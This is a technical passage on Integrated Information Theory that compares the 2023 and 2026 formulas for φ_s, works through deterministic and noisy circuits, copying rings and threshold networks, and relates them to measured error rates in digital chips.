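An OR gate reverses the AND gate's pattern. Its more informative output is 0, which occurs only if all its inputs were 0. XOR and COPY have the same value in both states because equally many input states lead to each output. For an AND gate, the gap between the two states grows quickly with the number of inputs. With four inputs, the value for output 1 is about 640 times the value for output 0. If all input states are equally common, this gate outputs 0, the less informative state, 15 times out of 16.

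The values in the table refer to all of a gate's inputs together. A two-input AND gate at 0 has more cause information about one input than about both. Input A was 0 with probability two thirds, and the informativeness is again 0.415 bits, so the cause information is 0.277 ibits, twice the value for the pair. This is again dilution, because the second input adds no informativeness but spreads the probability over more past states. When the gate is at 1, the cause information is higher for the pair, at 2 ibits compared with 1 for either input alone.

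Noise reduces the difference in cause information between the gate's two output states. If the two-input AND gate has a reliability of 0.9, the cause information drops from 2 to 1.19 ibits for output 1, but only from 0.138 to 0.117 ibits for output 0. The drop is larger for output 1 because without noise it has only one possible cause, and with noise it can also result from an error.

Taken as a whole system, the pair of exact AND gates, A and B, behaves in the same way. Its effect information is 2 ibits in state 11 and 0.415 in state 00, which are the single-state values averaged to give its EI. Its cause information is also 2 ibits in state 11, but only 0.138 in state 00.

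Albantakis and colleagues describe a larger, six-unit network in which degeneracy limits how big an entity can become. One unit, A, is a bottleneck that receives redundant inputs from the other five and sends redundant outputs back to them. Under IIT, A and one other unit form a two-unit entity, and each of the remaining four is an entity by itself. According to the paper, this is because the whole network's present state has many possible causes and effects, so larger groups have lower selectivity. The units are also moderately noisy, so the result shows the joint effect of noise and degeneracy.

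## The 2026 requirement that a system leave itself alternatives

The 2023 formulas favour deterministic circuits in which every state has its own successor. Mayner and colleagues reject that result. Their revision adds a second measure, which falls to zero when a system's state transitions become certain, and uses the smaller of this measure and intrinsic specification.

### The argument from the exact copying unit

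Mayner and colleagues start with a single unit that copies its own value perfectly and is now at 1. An experimenter can set the unit to 1 and then to 0, see it stay in each state, and conclude that it copies. But nobody resets the unit when it runs by itself. Because it is at 1, its next state must be 1 and its previous state must have been 1. They conclude that the unit cannot make a difference to itself, because from its own perspective there is only one option.

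IIT already required every unit to have at least two states. Under the 2023 formulas, it was enough that an experimenter could put the unit into another state. The 2026 revision also requires that the system, given its present state, have some chance of moving to a state other than its specified effect state and some chance of having come from a state other than its specified cause state.

### Differentiation and the minimum rule

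The new measure, intrinsic differentiation, uses the same mathematical tool as the old one, the highest value of p × log₂(p/q) over all states. For specification, p is the system's actual probability for a state and q is the baseline. For differentiation, p describes an imaginary system that goes to the specified state with certainty, and q is the actual system's probability. All other states have a p of 0 and contribute nothing, which leaves 1 × log₂(1/q):

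effect differentiation = −log₂ p(effect state | present)

cause differentiation = −log₂ p(cause state | present)

These probabilities are the two selectivities from the 2023 formulas.

Specification alone still picks the effect state and the cause state. Differentiation enters afterwards, and only for those two states. The system's intrinsic information is then the smallest of four numbers:

intrinsic information = min(effect specification, effect differentiation, cause specification, cause differentiation)

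For a single unit, φ_s equals this minimum. For a larger system, φ_s is the smallest of three numbers: the intrinsic information, and the cause-side and effect-side losses at the weakest cut. Mayner and colleagues justify taking minimums with IIT's "principle of minimal existence", which holds that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". A completely random system scores zero because it specifies nothing, and a fully deterministic one scores zero because it has no alternatives.

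### One unit at every reliability

For a copying unit whose reliability η is above one half, the specified cause and effect are the same state. On both the cause and effect sides, specification is still η·log₂(2η) and differentiation is −log₂ η.

| Reliability η | Specification (ibits) | Differentiation (ibits) | φ_s, 2026 formulas (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.158 |
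| 0.7 | 0.340 | 0.515 | 0.340 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.8 | 0.542 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The curves cross once, at a reliability of 0.744, where the unit's 2026 φ_s reaches its maximum of 0.427 ibits. Below the crossing, the 2023 and 2026 formulas give the same value. Above it, each improvement in reliability lowers the 2026 score, and a unit that is right nine times in ten scores slightly less than one that is right six times in ten.

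When reliability is close to perfect, φ_s is about 1.44 times the error rate, so the score falls smoothly to zero as errors disappear. Real chips have error rates far below 1%, so the 2026 formulas give a single bit a score barely above zero.

Tanabe independently reproduced the optimum and found 0.74401 and 0.42661 ibits. Tanabe used PyPhi, which has separate settings for the 2023 and 2026 formulas.

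The noise level that maximizes intrinsic information changes as a system grows. For n units that each copy a different unit, intrinsic information depends on n and on the chance that all of them copy correctly. Three such units reach their maximum, 1 ibit, when that chance is one half. Ten units reach 2 ibits at one quarter, and 27 units reach 3 ibits at one eighth. Under the 2023 formulas, systems of these sizes that copied without error had 3, 10 and 27 ibits.

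Mayner and colleagues plot the same trend for systems that spread their remaining probability evenly over all other states. Units with independent errors cannot produce that even spread, but independent copiers follow the same curve. These values are upper bounds on φ_s, and the weakest cut can make it much lower. In a ring of copying units, φ_s stays below 1 ibit at any size.

### Why many possible pasts do not rescue an exact system

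A degenerate circuit does have alternatives in its past. The exact AND pair at 00 has three equally likely pasts, so its cause differentiation is log₂ 3 = 1.585 ibits, well above its cause specification of 0.138 ibits. If only causes counted, the pair would score 0.138 ibits. But its next state is certain to be 00, so its effect differentiation is zero, and the minimum rule makes the score zero.

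The same holds for every exact system, even one that Tanabe notes is highly sensitive to cuts. The exact swap, for example, loses 2 ibits at its weakest cut.

When the four-unit system is compared with and without a defect in unit D, the version without a defect has the most intrinsic information under the 2023 formulas, but only the version with a noisy unit has any under the 2026 formulas.

| System | Intrinsic information, 2023 (ibits) | Effect differentiation | Cause differentiation | Intrinsic information, 2026 (ibits) |
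|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, four different rules | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D right with probability 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Exact, D has the same rule as A | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single noisy unit thus gives the whole system alternatives. If D became a fair coin, intrinsic information would rise further, to 1 ibit, although D would no longer respond to anything. The four units together would then fail the test for integration, with a φ_s of zero, because cutting D's inputs would not change its behavior.

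A noisy unit can still score zero, because the requirement applies to the current state's links to both the past and the future. For example, suppose a unit always stays at 0 but falls from 1 to 0 with probability one half at each step. Its next state is certain when it is at 0, and its previous state is certain when it is at 1, because only 1 leads to 1. The 2026 formulas give it zero in both states, while the 2023 formulas give it 0.5 ibits at 1 and 0.28 at 0.

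### Differentiation, entropy and noise

The published version contains two clarifications that are missing from the preprint Mayner and colleagues posted in October 2025. One is that intrinsic differentiation is not an entropy. Differentiation uses only the surprisal (−log₂ p) of the specified state, while entropy is the average surprisal over all states.

Effect differentiation depends only on how likely a system is to end up somewhere other than its specified state, although Mayner and colleagues describe the new requirement as a "repertoire" of alternatives, which suggests that their number matters. If a system goes to its specified state with probability one half, its effect differentiation is 1 ibit whether the other half of the probability is on one alternative or spread evenly over a million. The entropy would be 1 bit in the first case and about 11 bits in the second.

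The choice of formula also determines where the optimum lies. Using entropy rather than surprisal for the copying unit would make the curves cross at a reliability of about 0.84 instead of 0.744, with a peak of about 0.63 ibits. Mayner and colleagues wanted a measure that is zero for exact systems, rises as determinism falls and is expressed in ibits, but more than one formula meets these conditions. They do not offer a uniqueness proof like the one for effect specification, so the argument from the copying unit supports the zero at perfect reliability much better than it supports an optimum at 0.744.

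The other clarification distinguishes differentiation from indeterminism. Random transitions can give a system alternatives, but so can the grain of description. When many arrangements of small parts count as the same state of a larger unit, the larger unit's next state can be uncertain even though the parts are nearly deterministic. A zero for a circuit at the grain of its gates therefore does not establish a zero for the physical device at every grain.

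### Is there a reason to exclude exact systems?

The copying unit suits the argument best, because once it is at 1 it stays there. But an exact NOT unit, which flips at every step, also scores zero, as does an exact circuit that cycles through thousands of states. At any given moment, each of these systems has only one possible next state. One can accept that a permanently frozen unit makes no difference to itself and still doubt that the same is true of a machine that is always changing.

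A defender can answer that IIT evaluates a system in its current state, over one update, so a state the system will visit later is not an alternative now. This answer is consistent with the rest of the theory, but it assumes that existence is a property of a single moment, which critics of IIT need not accept.

The revision keeps the specification half of the measure, which raises a further difficulty. Specification compares the copying unit's next state with a baseline of one half, and the unit has that baseline only because an experimenter could set it to 0. If a state that only an experimenter can produce is not an alternative for the unit itself, it is unclear why that state should help determine how much the unit specifies. Mayner and colleagues treat specifying a state and having alternatives as separate requirements, both necessary, and leave the baseline unchanged.

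In *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, Griffith (2026) does not oppose a score of zero for deterministic systems in principle, but finds it unclear on what theoretical grounds they could not be conscious. Griffith compares successive versions of IIT on sixteen exact two-unit networks, two of which are mirror images of each other. Six of the fifteen distinct networks have a positive average φ_s under the 2023 formulas, and all fifteen have an average of zero under the revision.

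| What the two units do | Average φ_s, 2023 (ibits) | φ_s, 2026 (ibits) | Griffith's cause-side synergy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One takes the XOR of both, the other copies the first | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both take the XOR of both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One AND, one XOR | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both AND | 0.5 | 0 | 0.354 |
| One AND, the other copies the first | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

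The row of zeros comes from the effect side, although Griffith presents it as cause-side values. By the 2026 formulas, the two XOR gates still have 0.5 ibits of intrinsic information about their cause. φ_s is zero only because their next state is certain.

The XOR pair also shows a consequence of the minimum rule that is unrelated to determinism. The two gates always agree, so their present state has a baseline probability of one half. Cutting the connections between them makes them independent, and the probability of the present state drops to one quarter. The loss from the cut is therefore 1 ibit, twice the 0.5 ibits that the pair specifies about its cause. A cut that destroys more information than the pair specifies is hard to interpret, and the 2026 rule prevents this result by capping φ_s at intrinsic information. Griffith calls this way of forcing values back into range "a bit kludgy".

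Griffith's alternative uses synergy, the information that several sources provide jointly about a target and that none of them provides alone. Two units that copy each other have no synergy, because each has only one input. Griffith argues that a brain whose two hemispheres only copied their states back and forth would not have a single, unified experience. On this view, the 2023 formulas are wrong to treat copying as the highest form of integration, and a rule against determinism removes the high score for the wrong reason.

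The comparison is less damaging to the revision than it looks. The table gives synergy values only for causes. When Griffith takes the smaller of the cause and effect values, as IIT does, the synergy measure closest to IIT is also zero for every exact network in the comparison. Another of the measures is by definition zero for all deterministic systems, and Griffith recommends it to anyone who insists on that property. So the disagreement is mostly about the reason for the zeros, and Griffith is right that a single frozen unit is weak grounds for them.

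### Exact circuits with unlimited scores under the 2023 formulas

The requirement's effect is clearest in circuits that the older formulas rate very highly. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies N units in a circle. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and the next two are on. When N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the ring's transition matrix is a permutation matrix, so its EI is the maximum, N bits.

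Mayeux proved that, under the 2023 formulas, the whole ring in these circuits is a complex in every state. Its φ_s is at least 4 ibits, and every smaller set of its units has a φ_s below 4 ibits. Language models wrote the formal proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

In the proof, a cut that severs any input of one of these gates makes the gate output 0 or 1 with equal probability, which halves the probability of the specified state. The loss in ibits therefore equals the number of gates that the cut affects. In the whole ring, the weakest cut affects at least four gates. In any smaller set, some cut affects only one gate but counts as a large cut, which keeps φ_s below 4.

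The other result concerns Φ, which adds up distinctions (subsets of units that specify a cause and an effect as a whole) and relations (overlaps between distinctions). In a ring of N units that are all on, every run of three or more neighbouring units is a distinction. At least N²/8 of these runs share any given unit, and every group of two or more runs that share a unit forms a relation. Each additional run roughly doubles the number of groups, so Φ grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of N²/8, apart from much smaller factors. Mayeux's lower bound is about 27 million for 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40.

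When every unit is on, each gate receives three 1s and stays on, so the ring never changes. It is the frozen copying unit on a larger scale, with a Φ of at least 10⁴⁶. Under the 2026 formulas, φ_s is zero in every state, and no ring in the family is a complex at this grain. The theorem is still correct for the 2023 definitions, which Mayeux formalised.

Critics have long cited the high scores IIT gives to simple circuits as evidence against the theory. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, continued a public dispute about a circuit that decodes Reed–Solomon codes, a standard way to correct errors in stored data. According to IIT, a large enough version of the circuit would be far more conscious than a human. Tononi's reply, whose title mentions "the conscious grid", defended this implication instead of changing the theory.

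The revision removes that implication for circuits that never err. This counts in its favour for anyone who finds the implication absurd, but Mayner and colleagues do not offer it as a reason. They say they made the change for a conceptual reason, to match the mathematics to the requirement that a system's causal power exist for the system itself. They also connect the change to free will, with differentiation as the availability of alternatives and specification as the ability to select one.

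### What the revision leaves unchanged

The revision avoids such cases only if the circuits are exact. It changes only φ_s, the number used to determine which systems count as entities. For everything else, including the formulas for distinctions, relations and Φ, Mayner and colleagues refer readers to the 2023 paper by Albantakis and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues also treat φ_s, the structure of distinctions and relations, and Φ as separate outputs of the theory. Their review appeared nine days after the published revision but still uses the 2023 version.

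As errors disappear, φ_s falls smoothly to zero, whereas Φ stays near its full value and then vanishes. A copying unit with a reliability of 0.999999 has a φ_s of about 0.0000014 ibits. Because this is above zero, the unit counts as an entity if it has no overlapping rivals. Its one distinction still has a value of almost exactly 1 ibit, because the 2023 formula for distinctions contains no differentiation term. At a reliability of exactly 1, the unit is not an entity and has no Φ.

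The same calculation applies to Mayeux's ring. Suppose that each of 20 gates errs independently once in a million steps. The ring's differentiation is the sum of the gates' contributions, about 0.00003 ibits. This is far below the ring's other quantities, so it sets φ_s. Any smaller set of gates has fewer contributions and therefore a lower φ_s, so the whole ring is a complex again. Errors this rare barely affect the distinctions and relations, so Φ should remain very large.

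An error rate of one in a million steps per gate is enough to restore an entity that the 2026 formulas exclude when the gates are perfect. Preventing this would require adding a differentiation term for distinctions as well, or a rule that ties Φ to the size of φ_s.

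## Noise in connected networks: rings and threshold units

A single copying unit has no parts to separate, so its φ_s depends only on its reliability. In a network, φ_s also depends on how much the system loses when the connections between its parts are cut, which depends on both the wiring and the noise. Tanabe worked out the combined effect of wiring and noise exactly for units that copy one another in a ring. For more complicated networks, only computed examples exist.

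### What a cut does to the probabilities

Cutting a connection replaces its signal with a fair coin flip, so one averages the receiving unit's behaviour equally over all possible values of the lost input. For example, a copying unit with reliability 0.9 whose neighbour is at 1 goes to 1 with probability 0.9 when the connection is intact. When the connection is cut, the input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and it is 0.5 whatever the unit's reliability.

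For a gate with several inputs, the effect of cutting inputs depends on the gate. An exact AND gate with both inputs at 1 outputs 1 with certainty. Cutting one input lowers that probability to 0.5, and cutting both lowers it to 0.25. For an exact XOR gate, cutting either one input or both lowers the probability of the original output to 0.5.

Albantakis and colleagues describe cut connections as "noised", which can be confusing in a discussion of noisy hardware. The coin is a step in the calculation and has nothing to do with the device's own errors, so a perfect circuit gets the same coins as an unreliable one. The device's errors are already in the transition probability matrix, and they stay there for every connection that the cut leaves alone. The coins are also independent, so if one unit sends its value across the cut to two others, each gets its own coin, although in the real device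 both would receive the same signal.

### The ring formula

Suppose that n units form a ring, each copying its neighbour with reliability η, and that all of them are at 1. The effect state is again all 1s, which has probability ηⁿ. If a cut severs k of the ring's links, k units go to 1 with probability one half instead of η, so the probability of the effect state becomes ηⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ᵏ. The loss is the intact probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

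loss = ηⁿ × log₂( ηⁿ / (ηⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ᵏ) ) = k·ηⁿ·log₂(2η)

The cause side gives the same value, because each state of the ring has one favoured predecessor just as it has one favoured successor.

The next step is to find the weakest cut, the one with the smallest loss per connection that it could sever. Every cut of the ring has the same factor ηⁿ·log₂(2η), so noise has no influence on which cut is weakest. Only the number of real links and the number of possible connections matter. For a ring of seven units, the main candidates are:

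| Cut | Links severed | Connections it could sever | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction only, between groups of 3 and 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.083 |
| Both directions, between groups of 3 and 4 | 2 | 24 | 0.083 |
| Groups of 2, 2 and 3, leaving connections from one pair to the other | 2 | 28 | 0.071 |
| Groups of 2, 2 and 3, all directions | 3 | 32 | 0.094 |

The cut with the lowest ratio removes the inputs of the first pair, the outputs of the second pair, and the inputs and outputs of the remaining three units. Signals can still pass from the first pair to the second, so one of the three links between the groups remains. Tanabe proves that a cut of this kind, which severs two links, is the weakest in every ring of three or more units. A computer search of all cuts of rings with up to eight units, more than 510,000 cuts for the largest, agrees with the proof.

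In a ring of two units, cutting one link and cutting both give the same ratio. IIT's rule for ties picks the cut with the larger loss, which again severs two links. At a reliability of 0.75, this choice doubles the pair's score from 0.329 to 0.658 ibits.

With k = 2, the loss is 2ηⁿ·log₂(2η). The 2026 formulas compare this with the ring's intrinsic specification, which is n/2 times as large and so never sets the limit, and with its differentiation, −log₂ ηⁿ. The result is:

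φ_s = min{ 2ηⁿ·log₂(2η), −n·log₂ η }

As reliability rises from 0.5 to 1, the loss at the weakest cut grows from 0 to 2 ibits, while differentiation falls from n ibits to 0. The two curves cross once, and φ_s is highest at the crossing.

| Units in the ring | Best reliability | Best error rate | Maximum φ_s (ibits) | Chance that all units copy correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.772 | 22.8% | 0.747 | 0.596 |
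| 3 | 0.827 | 17.3% | 0.822 | 0.566 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 11.6% | 0.888 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 6.3% | 0.943 | 0.520 |

In a large ring of n units, φ_s is highest when each unit's error rate is about (ln 2)/n, or roughly 0.69/n, and this maximum approaches 1 ibit from below as n grows. At that error rate, each unit is almost perfect, but the ring as a whole makes at least one error in about half of its steps.

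The maximum stays below 1 ibit because differentiation and loss cross at a point where differentiation is below 1 ibit. At the reliability where all units copy correctly exactly half the time, differentiation is 1 ibit but the loss is only 1 − 1/n, so the two must cross at a slightly higher reliability, where differentiation is lower.

### Two versions, one ring

Under the 2023 formulas, φ_s is just the loss at the weakest cut. A noise-free ring of any size has a φ_s of 2 ibits, and noise can only lower it. Albantakis and colleagues computed φ_s for a noisy ring of six units with a reliability of 0.982 and got 1.74 ibits, close to the formula's 1.75. The same ring has a differentiation of only 0.157 ibits, so that is its φ_s under the 2026 formulas.

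They also say that adding units to such a ring would not change its φ_s. This is exactly true only without noise. At the same reliability, a ring of twelve units would have a φ_s of 1.57 ibits under the 2023 formulas.

The two versions differ most in how the score changes with size. Here the error rate stays at 1% and the ring grows:

| Units in the ring | φ_s, 2023 (ibits) | φ_s, 2026 (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
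| 2 | 1.93 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 0.145 |
| 50 | 1.19 | 0.725 |
| 68 | 0.995 | 0.986 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The older formulas give their highest value for the smallest ring, while the newer ones peak at 68 units, because 68 small chances of error add up to a substantial chance that the ring leaves its specified state. In larger rings, errors are so common that the cut has little further effect, and the two versions agree.

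The maximum of 1 ibit applies to rings of copying units, where the weakest cut severs two links. In Mayeux's ring of XOR gates, the weakest cut disrupts at least four gates. Mayeux considered only error-free gates, but the same reasoning works if each gate errs independently. A disrupted gate again gives the right output with probability one half instead of η, so the loss is at least 4ηⁿ·log₂(2η). For large rings, the maximum φ_s is at least 1.46 ibits. If the weakest cut disrupts exactly four gates, φ_s peaks at an error rate of about 1/n. Richer wiring thus raises the maximum φ_s and lets a system benefit from more noise.

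### Same noise, same predictions, different wiring

If each of n units copies one unit and is copied by one unit, the network is either a single ring or two or more separate loops, counting a unit that copies itself as a loop of one. Cutting between separate loops severs no links, so there is no loss and φ_s for the whole network is zero at every reliability.

As in Tanabe's three-unit example, the network's predictions when all units are at 1 reveal none of this. All the arrangements also have the same intrinsic specification and the same differentiation. Effective information uses the whole matrix but does not distinguish them either. At a reliability of 0.75, it is 0.566 bits for all six possible networks of three units. Only two of the six are rings, so only they have a positive φ_s.

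Only one in n of the possible arrangements of n units is a single ring, so rings become rarer as networks grow. Of the 3,628,800 ways to connect ten units, 362,880 are rings. The other nine tenths are not integrated as wholes, although each of their loops can be an entity. At a reliability of 0.75, smaller loops score higher, with 0.658 ibits for two units, 0.494 for three and 0.278 for five.

Tanabe set out to compare IIT with the free-energy principle, a theory of how brains predict and act. In a single state, one of that theory's measures depends only on the predicted next states, so it cannot determine φ_s. Whether the predictions for a ring and for units that copy themselves are identical depends on the state. If one unit is at 0, a ring passes the 0 on to the next unit, but a unit that copies itself keeps it. The ring's φ_s follows the same formula in every state, because swapping the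 labels 0 and 1 on any unit leaves the calculation unchanged.

However, the formula covers only networks in which every unit has a single input, all units have the same error rate, and nothing outside the network affects them. Tanabe describes the networks as toy systems, not neural circuits, and calculates only φ_s, not the distinctions and relations that make up Φ.

### Threshold units with adjustable noise

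Units with several inputs need another kind of rule. In many IIT examples, a unit is either on (+1) or off (−1) and adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights of a unit's inputs sum to 1. The unit then turns on with this probability, called a logistic function:

p(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−K × weighted sum of inputs))

The parameter K sets how steeply the probability rises as the sum goes from −1 to +1. At K = 0 the unit takes either state with equal probability, and at very large K it follows the sign of its inputs almost without error. Mayner and colleagues call K a temperature, but it acts as an inverse temperature, since a higher K means less noise.

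| K | All inputs on (sum 1) | Mostly on (sum 0.5) | Balanced (sum 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.775 | 0.685 | 0.596 | 0.5 |
| 2.84 | 0.945 | 0.805 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.5 |

A threshold unit with several inputs is most predictable when they agree and completely random when they cancel, so the noise in a network of such units changes with the network's state. A threshold unit with only one input is a copying unit, with a fixed reliability of 1/(1 + e^(−K)). The six-unit ring that Albantakis and colleagues computed had K = 4, so its reliability was 0.982.

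Threshold networks can also have the same predictions and different scores. Marshall and colleagues compared three networks of four units with K = 3 and all units off. Because the weights into each unit sum to 1, every unit in all three networks stays off with probability 0.953, and the whole network stays off with probability 0.82. The networks differ only in their weights:

| Strongest connections | φ_s, 2023 (ibits) | Share of intrinsic information |
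|---|---|---|
| A symmetric loop through all four units | 0.339 | 48.1% |
| Two pairs, weakly joined | 0.148 | 21.2% |
| Three units, with a fourth weakly attached | 0.063 | 10.0% |

The scores in the table use the 2023 formulas. All three networks have an effect differentiation of 0.28 ibits (−log₂ 0.82). Under the 2026 formulas, this would lower the symmetric loop's score from 0.339 to 0.28 and leave the other two unchanged. At this noise level, weak points in the wiring affect the scores more than the 2026 requirement does.

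The loop's score under the 2023 formulas comes from the cause side because of degeneracy. If one unit is on and the other three are off, the network returns to all off with probability 0.39. There are four such states, and together they are a more likely past than all off itself, which has a backward probability of only 0.31. Copying rings avoid this because each of their states has one clearly favoured predecessor. Threshold units discard small differences in their inputs, so a network of them can be degenerate even if its units follow their rules reliably.

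In another example, Marshall and colleagues built up a group one unit at a time, using units with K = 2 whose strongest connections form a loop of five. Intrinsic information rose with every added unit, but φ_s stayed low until the fifth unit closed the loop, when it rose substantially to 0.12 ibits. Before that, φ_s was low because there was always a cut that avoided the strong connections. Elsewhere in the same network, two units with K = 0.2 formed their own entity with 0.06 ibits, although each follows its inputs only 55% of the time even when they all agree. Very noisy units can still form an entity because a candidate only has to score higher than the candidates that overlap it.

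### The six-unit network

Mayner and colleagues varied K in a network of six threshold units with different patterns of connections. Albantakis and colleagues had introduced this network with K = 4, one unit on and five off. Under the 2023 formulas, all six units together were a complex, with 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits. A high φ_s does not imply a high Φ. The six-unit copying ring, with the same K and in the same state, had a Φ of 7.65, because each of its distinctions involves a single unit and there are few relations between them.

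Under the 2026 formulas, the six units form a single complex when K is above about 0.775. Below that value, the largest complexes have two units, probably because of dilution. At K = 0.775, a unit whose inputs all agree follows them only about 68% of the time, so six such units rarely end up in the specified state together, whereas two often do. The new requirement does not cause the break-up, because differentiation limits φ_s only when K is above about 2.84.

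Above 2.84, differentiation sets the score, and since differentiation falls as K rises, so does φ_s. It is highest at an intermediate K. The original value of 4 is therefore already too deterministic for the best score, though the six units still form a complex there. (A figure caption in the October 2025 preprint reverses the two regimes and has differentiation setting φ_s at low K. The text and the formulas agree that it does so at high K.)

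The whole network still scores higher than its parts at high K, for a reason that applies to other networks too. The units' next states are independent given the present one, so effect differentiation adds up over units. If effect differentiation limits the whole system's φ_s, any subset that specifies the same next states for its units has less of it and must score lower. Near-determinism thus lowers a connected network's score without giving its parts an advantage over the whole.

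The values 0.775 and 2.84 are specific to this network and its weights. In a ring of six copying units, differentiation becomes the limit at a K of about 2.2, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.90. The ring also never breaks up into smaller complexes, because removing any unit breaks the only loop and leaves no smaller group with a positive φ_s. Mayner and colleagues did not vary the weights or report how the thresholds change with the network's state, so their example shows that such thresholds exist but not where they would lie in a larger or less regular network.

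## Error rates of digital circuits and what they put in the matrix

The modeller chooses the error rate in rings and threshold networks, but in a digital chip the device determines it, and engineers can calculate or measure it. Error rates in chips are many orders of magnitude lower than in those examples.

### How a gate removes noise

A logic gate represents 0 as a voltage near zero and 1 as a voltage near the supply voltage, which is about 0.7 volts in a modern chip. Its output changes only when an input crosses a threshold near the middle. A disturbance on a wire therefore makes the next gate respond incorrectly only if it pushes the voltage past that threshold, which is up to 0.35 volts away. Engineers call this distance the noise margin.

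Each gate also restores the signal. Its transistors connect the output either to the supply or to ground, so an input of 0.1 volts that should have been 0 still produces almost the right output voltage. Each gate in a chain therefore removes most of the noise from the gate before, whereas noise adds up along a chain of analogue amplifiers.

Signals take different times to pass through different gates, so some outputs are briefly wrong. Registers, the circuits that hold values between steps, avoid storing these errors by copying their inputs only when the clock ticks, after the gates have settled. One clock cycle is therefore a natural time step for a transition probability matrix whose units are the registers.

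A common type of memory cell consists of two inverters (gates that output the opposite of their input), each driving the other. The loop keeps restoring its own signal and so holds its value. Described as one unit, the cell is IIT's copying bit with a reliability extremely close to 1.

### Heat alone almost never flips a gate

Heat makes electrons move at random, so the voltage on a wire fluctuates even without other disturbances. A wire and the gates it drives store charge like a capacitor, and at equilibrium the fluctuation has an average energy of kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A capacitance C at voltage V stores energy CV²/2, so the typical voltage fluctuation is √(kT/C), or about 9 millivolts for a very small capacitance of 0.05 femtofarad at room temperature.

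A margin of 0.35 volts is then about 38 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that it exceeds this margin when a register copies the wire is roughly 10⁻³²³. If a hundred billion such wires had each had a trillion independent chances of error per second since the Big Bang, the expected number of errors would still be below 10⁻²⁸⁰.

The chance depends very steeply on the margin:

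| Noise margin | Standard deviations | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 350 mV | 38 | about 10⁻³²³ |
| 100 mV | 11 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 50 mV | 5.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 mV | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The last row is the error rate at which a single copying unit reaches its highest φ_s under the 2026 formulas. A gate with this capacitance would reach that error rate only if its margin were smaller than its typical noise.

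### The errors that chips do make

Heat causes a negligible share of errors at full voltage, so the errors in working chips have other causes. One is radiation, since a particle from cosmic rays or from the chip's own packaging can deposit enough charge to flip a stored bit without damaging the hardware. Engineers call this a soft error. According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), the industry around the early 2010s considered soft errors, variations in supply voltage and ageing circuits to be the main challenges. Engineers have since developed protections against all three.

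Mitra and colleagues, who studied Google's data centres, are more concerned about manufacturing defects that factory tests miss. About 5,000 chips per million turn out to have such a defect over their lifetime, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million can corrupt results silently, meaning that a program finishes normally with a wrong answer. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better, although manufacturers test them more. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which collects published failure figures, gives a similar rate for Meta, about one machine in 1,000.

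Chips with such a defect have shown error rates far above those of soft errors. The median in Google's tests of known faulty processors was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days of continuous checking. Faulty AI accelerators running real training jobs had a median of 916,000.

If one chip in 1,000 is faulty at this rate, the average over all chips is about 820 silent errors per billion chip-hours. A cluster of 16,384 chips would then produce an error roughly every three days. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports figures from Meta that imply an expected rate of one error every one to two weeks in a large training run. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that the size of the run is unspecified and operators remove faulty chips when they find them.

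Failures that stop the machine are much more common than silent errors. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and hardware accounted for roughly half of the interruptions. A crash ends the operation that the matrix describes, rather than adding a small probability to each row. Only errors that let the machine carry on count as noise in IIT's sense.

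A defective gate is not necessarily noisy. If it always gives the same wrong output for the same inputs, it follows a different rule, and its rows still contain only 0s and 1s. Mitra and colleagues observed that faulty chips do not err every time they run the same workload, because the chip's internal state, voltage, frequency and temperature vary. If the matrix leaves out these conditions, their influence appears as an error rate.

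### From failures per billion hours to an error per step

Engineers usually count failures per billion hours, but the entries in a transition probability matrix are probabilities per step. Suppose, as a round figure, that a memory has 1,000 soft errors per megabit per billion hours. Each bit then flips with probability 10⁻¹² per hour, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per second. At a clock speed of one gigahertz, a billion ticks per second, the error rate is 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵ per bit per tick.

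The same conversion turns 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours into 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per chip per tick. If a single gate causes these errors, this is an estimate of its average error rate. The true rate could be higher, because some errors never reach an output.

Published figures do not always allow such a conversion. In a six-month test at the physics laboratory CERN in 2007, about 1.2 in every billion bytes written to storage came back permanently corrupted. This is a share of stored data, not a rate per step, and it includes errors from every stage between writing and reading a file. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also cites a rise in soft errors from one failure per year in chips with 65-nanometre features to one every 1.5 hours at 16 nanometres. Without the number of bits, it is unclear whether this nearly 6,000-fold increase came from less reliable bits or from more bits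 per system.

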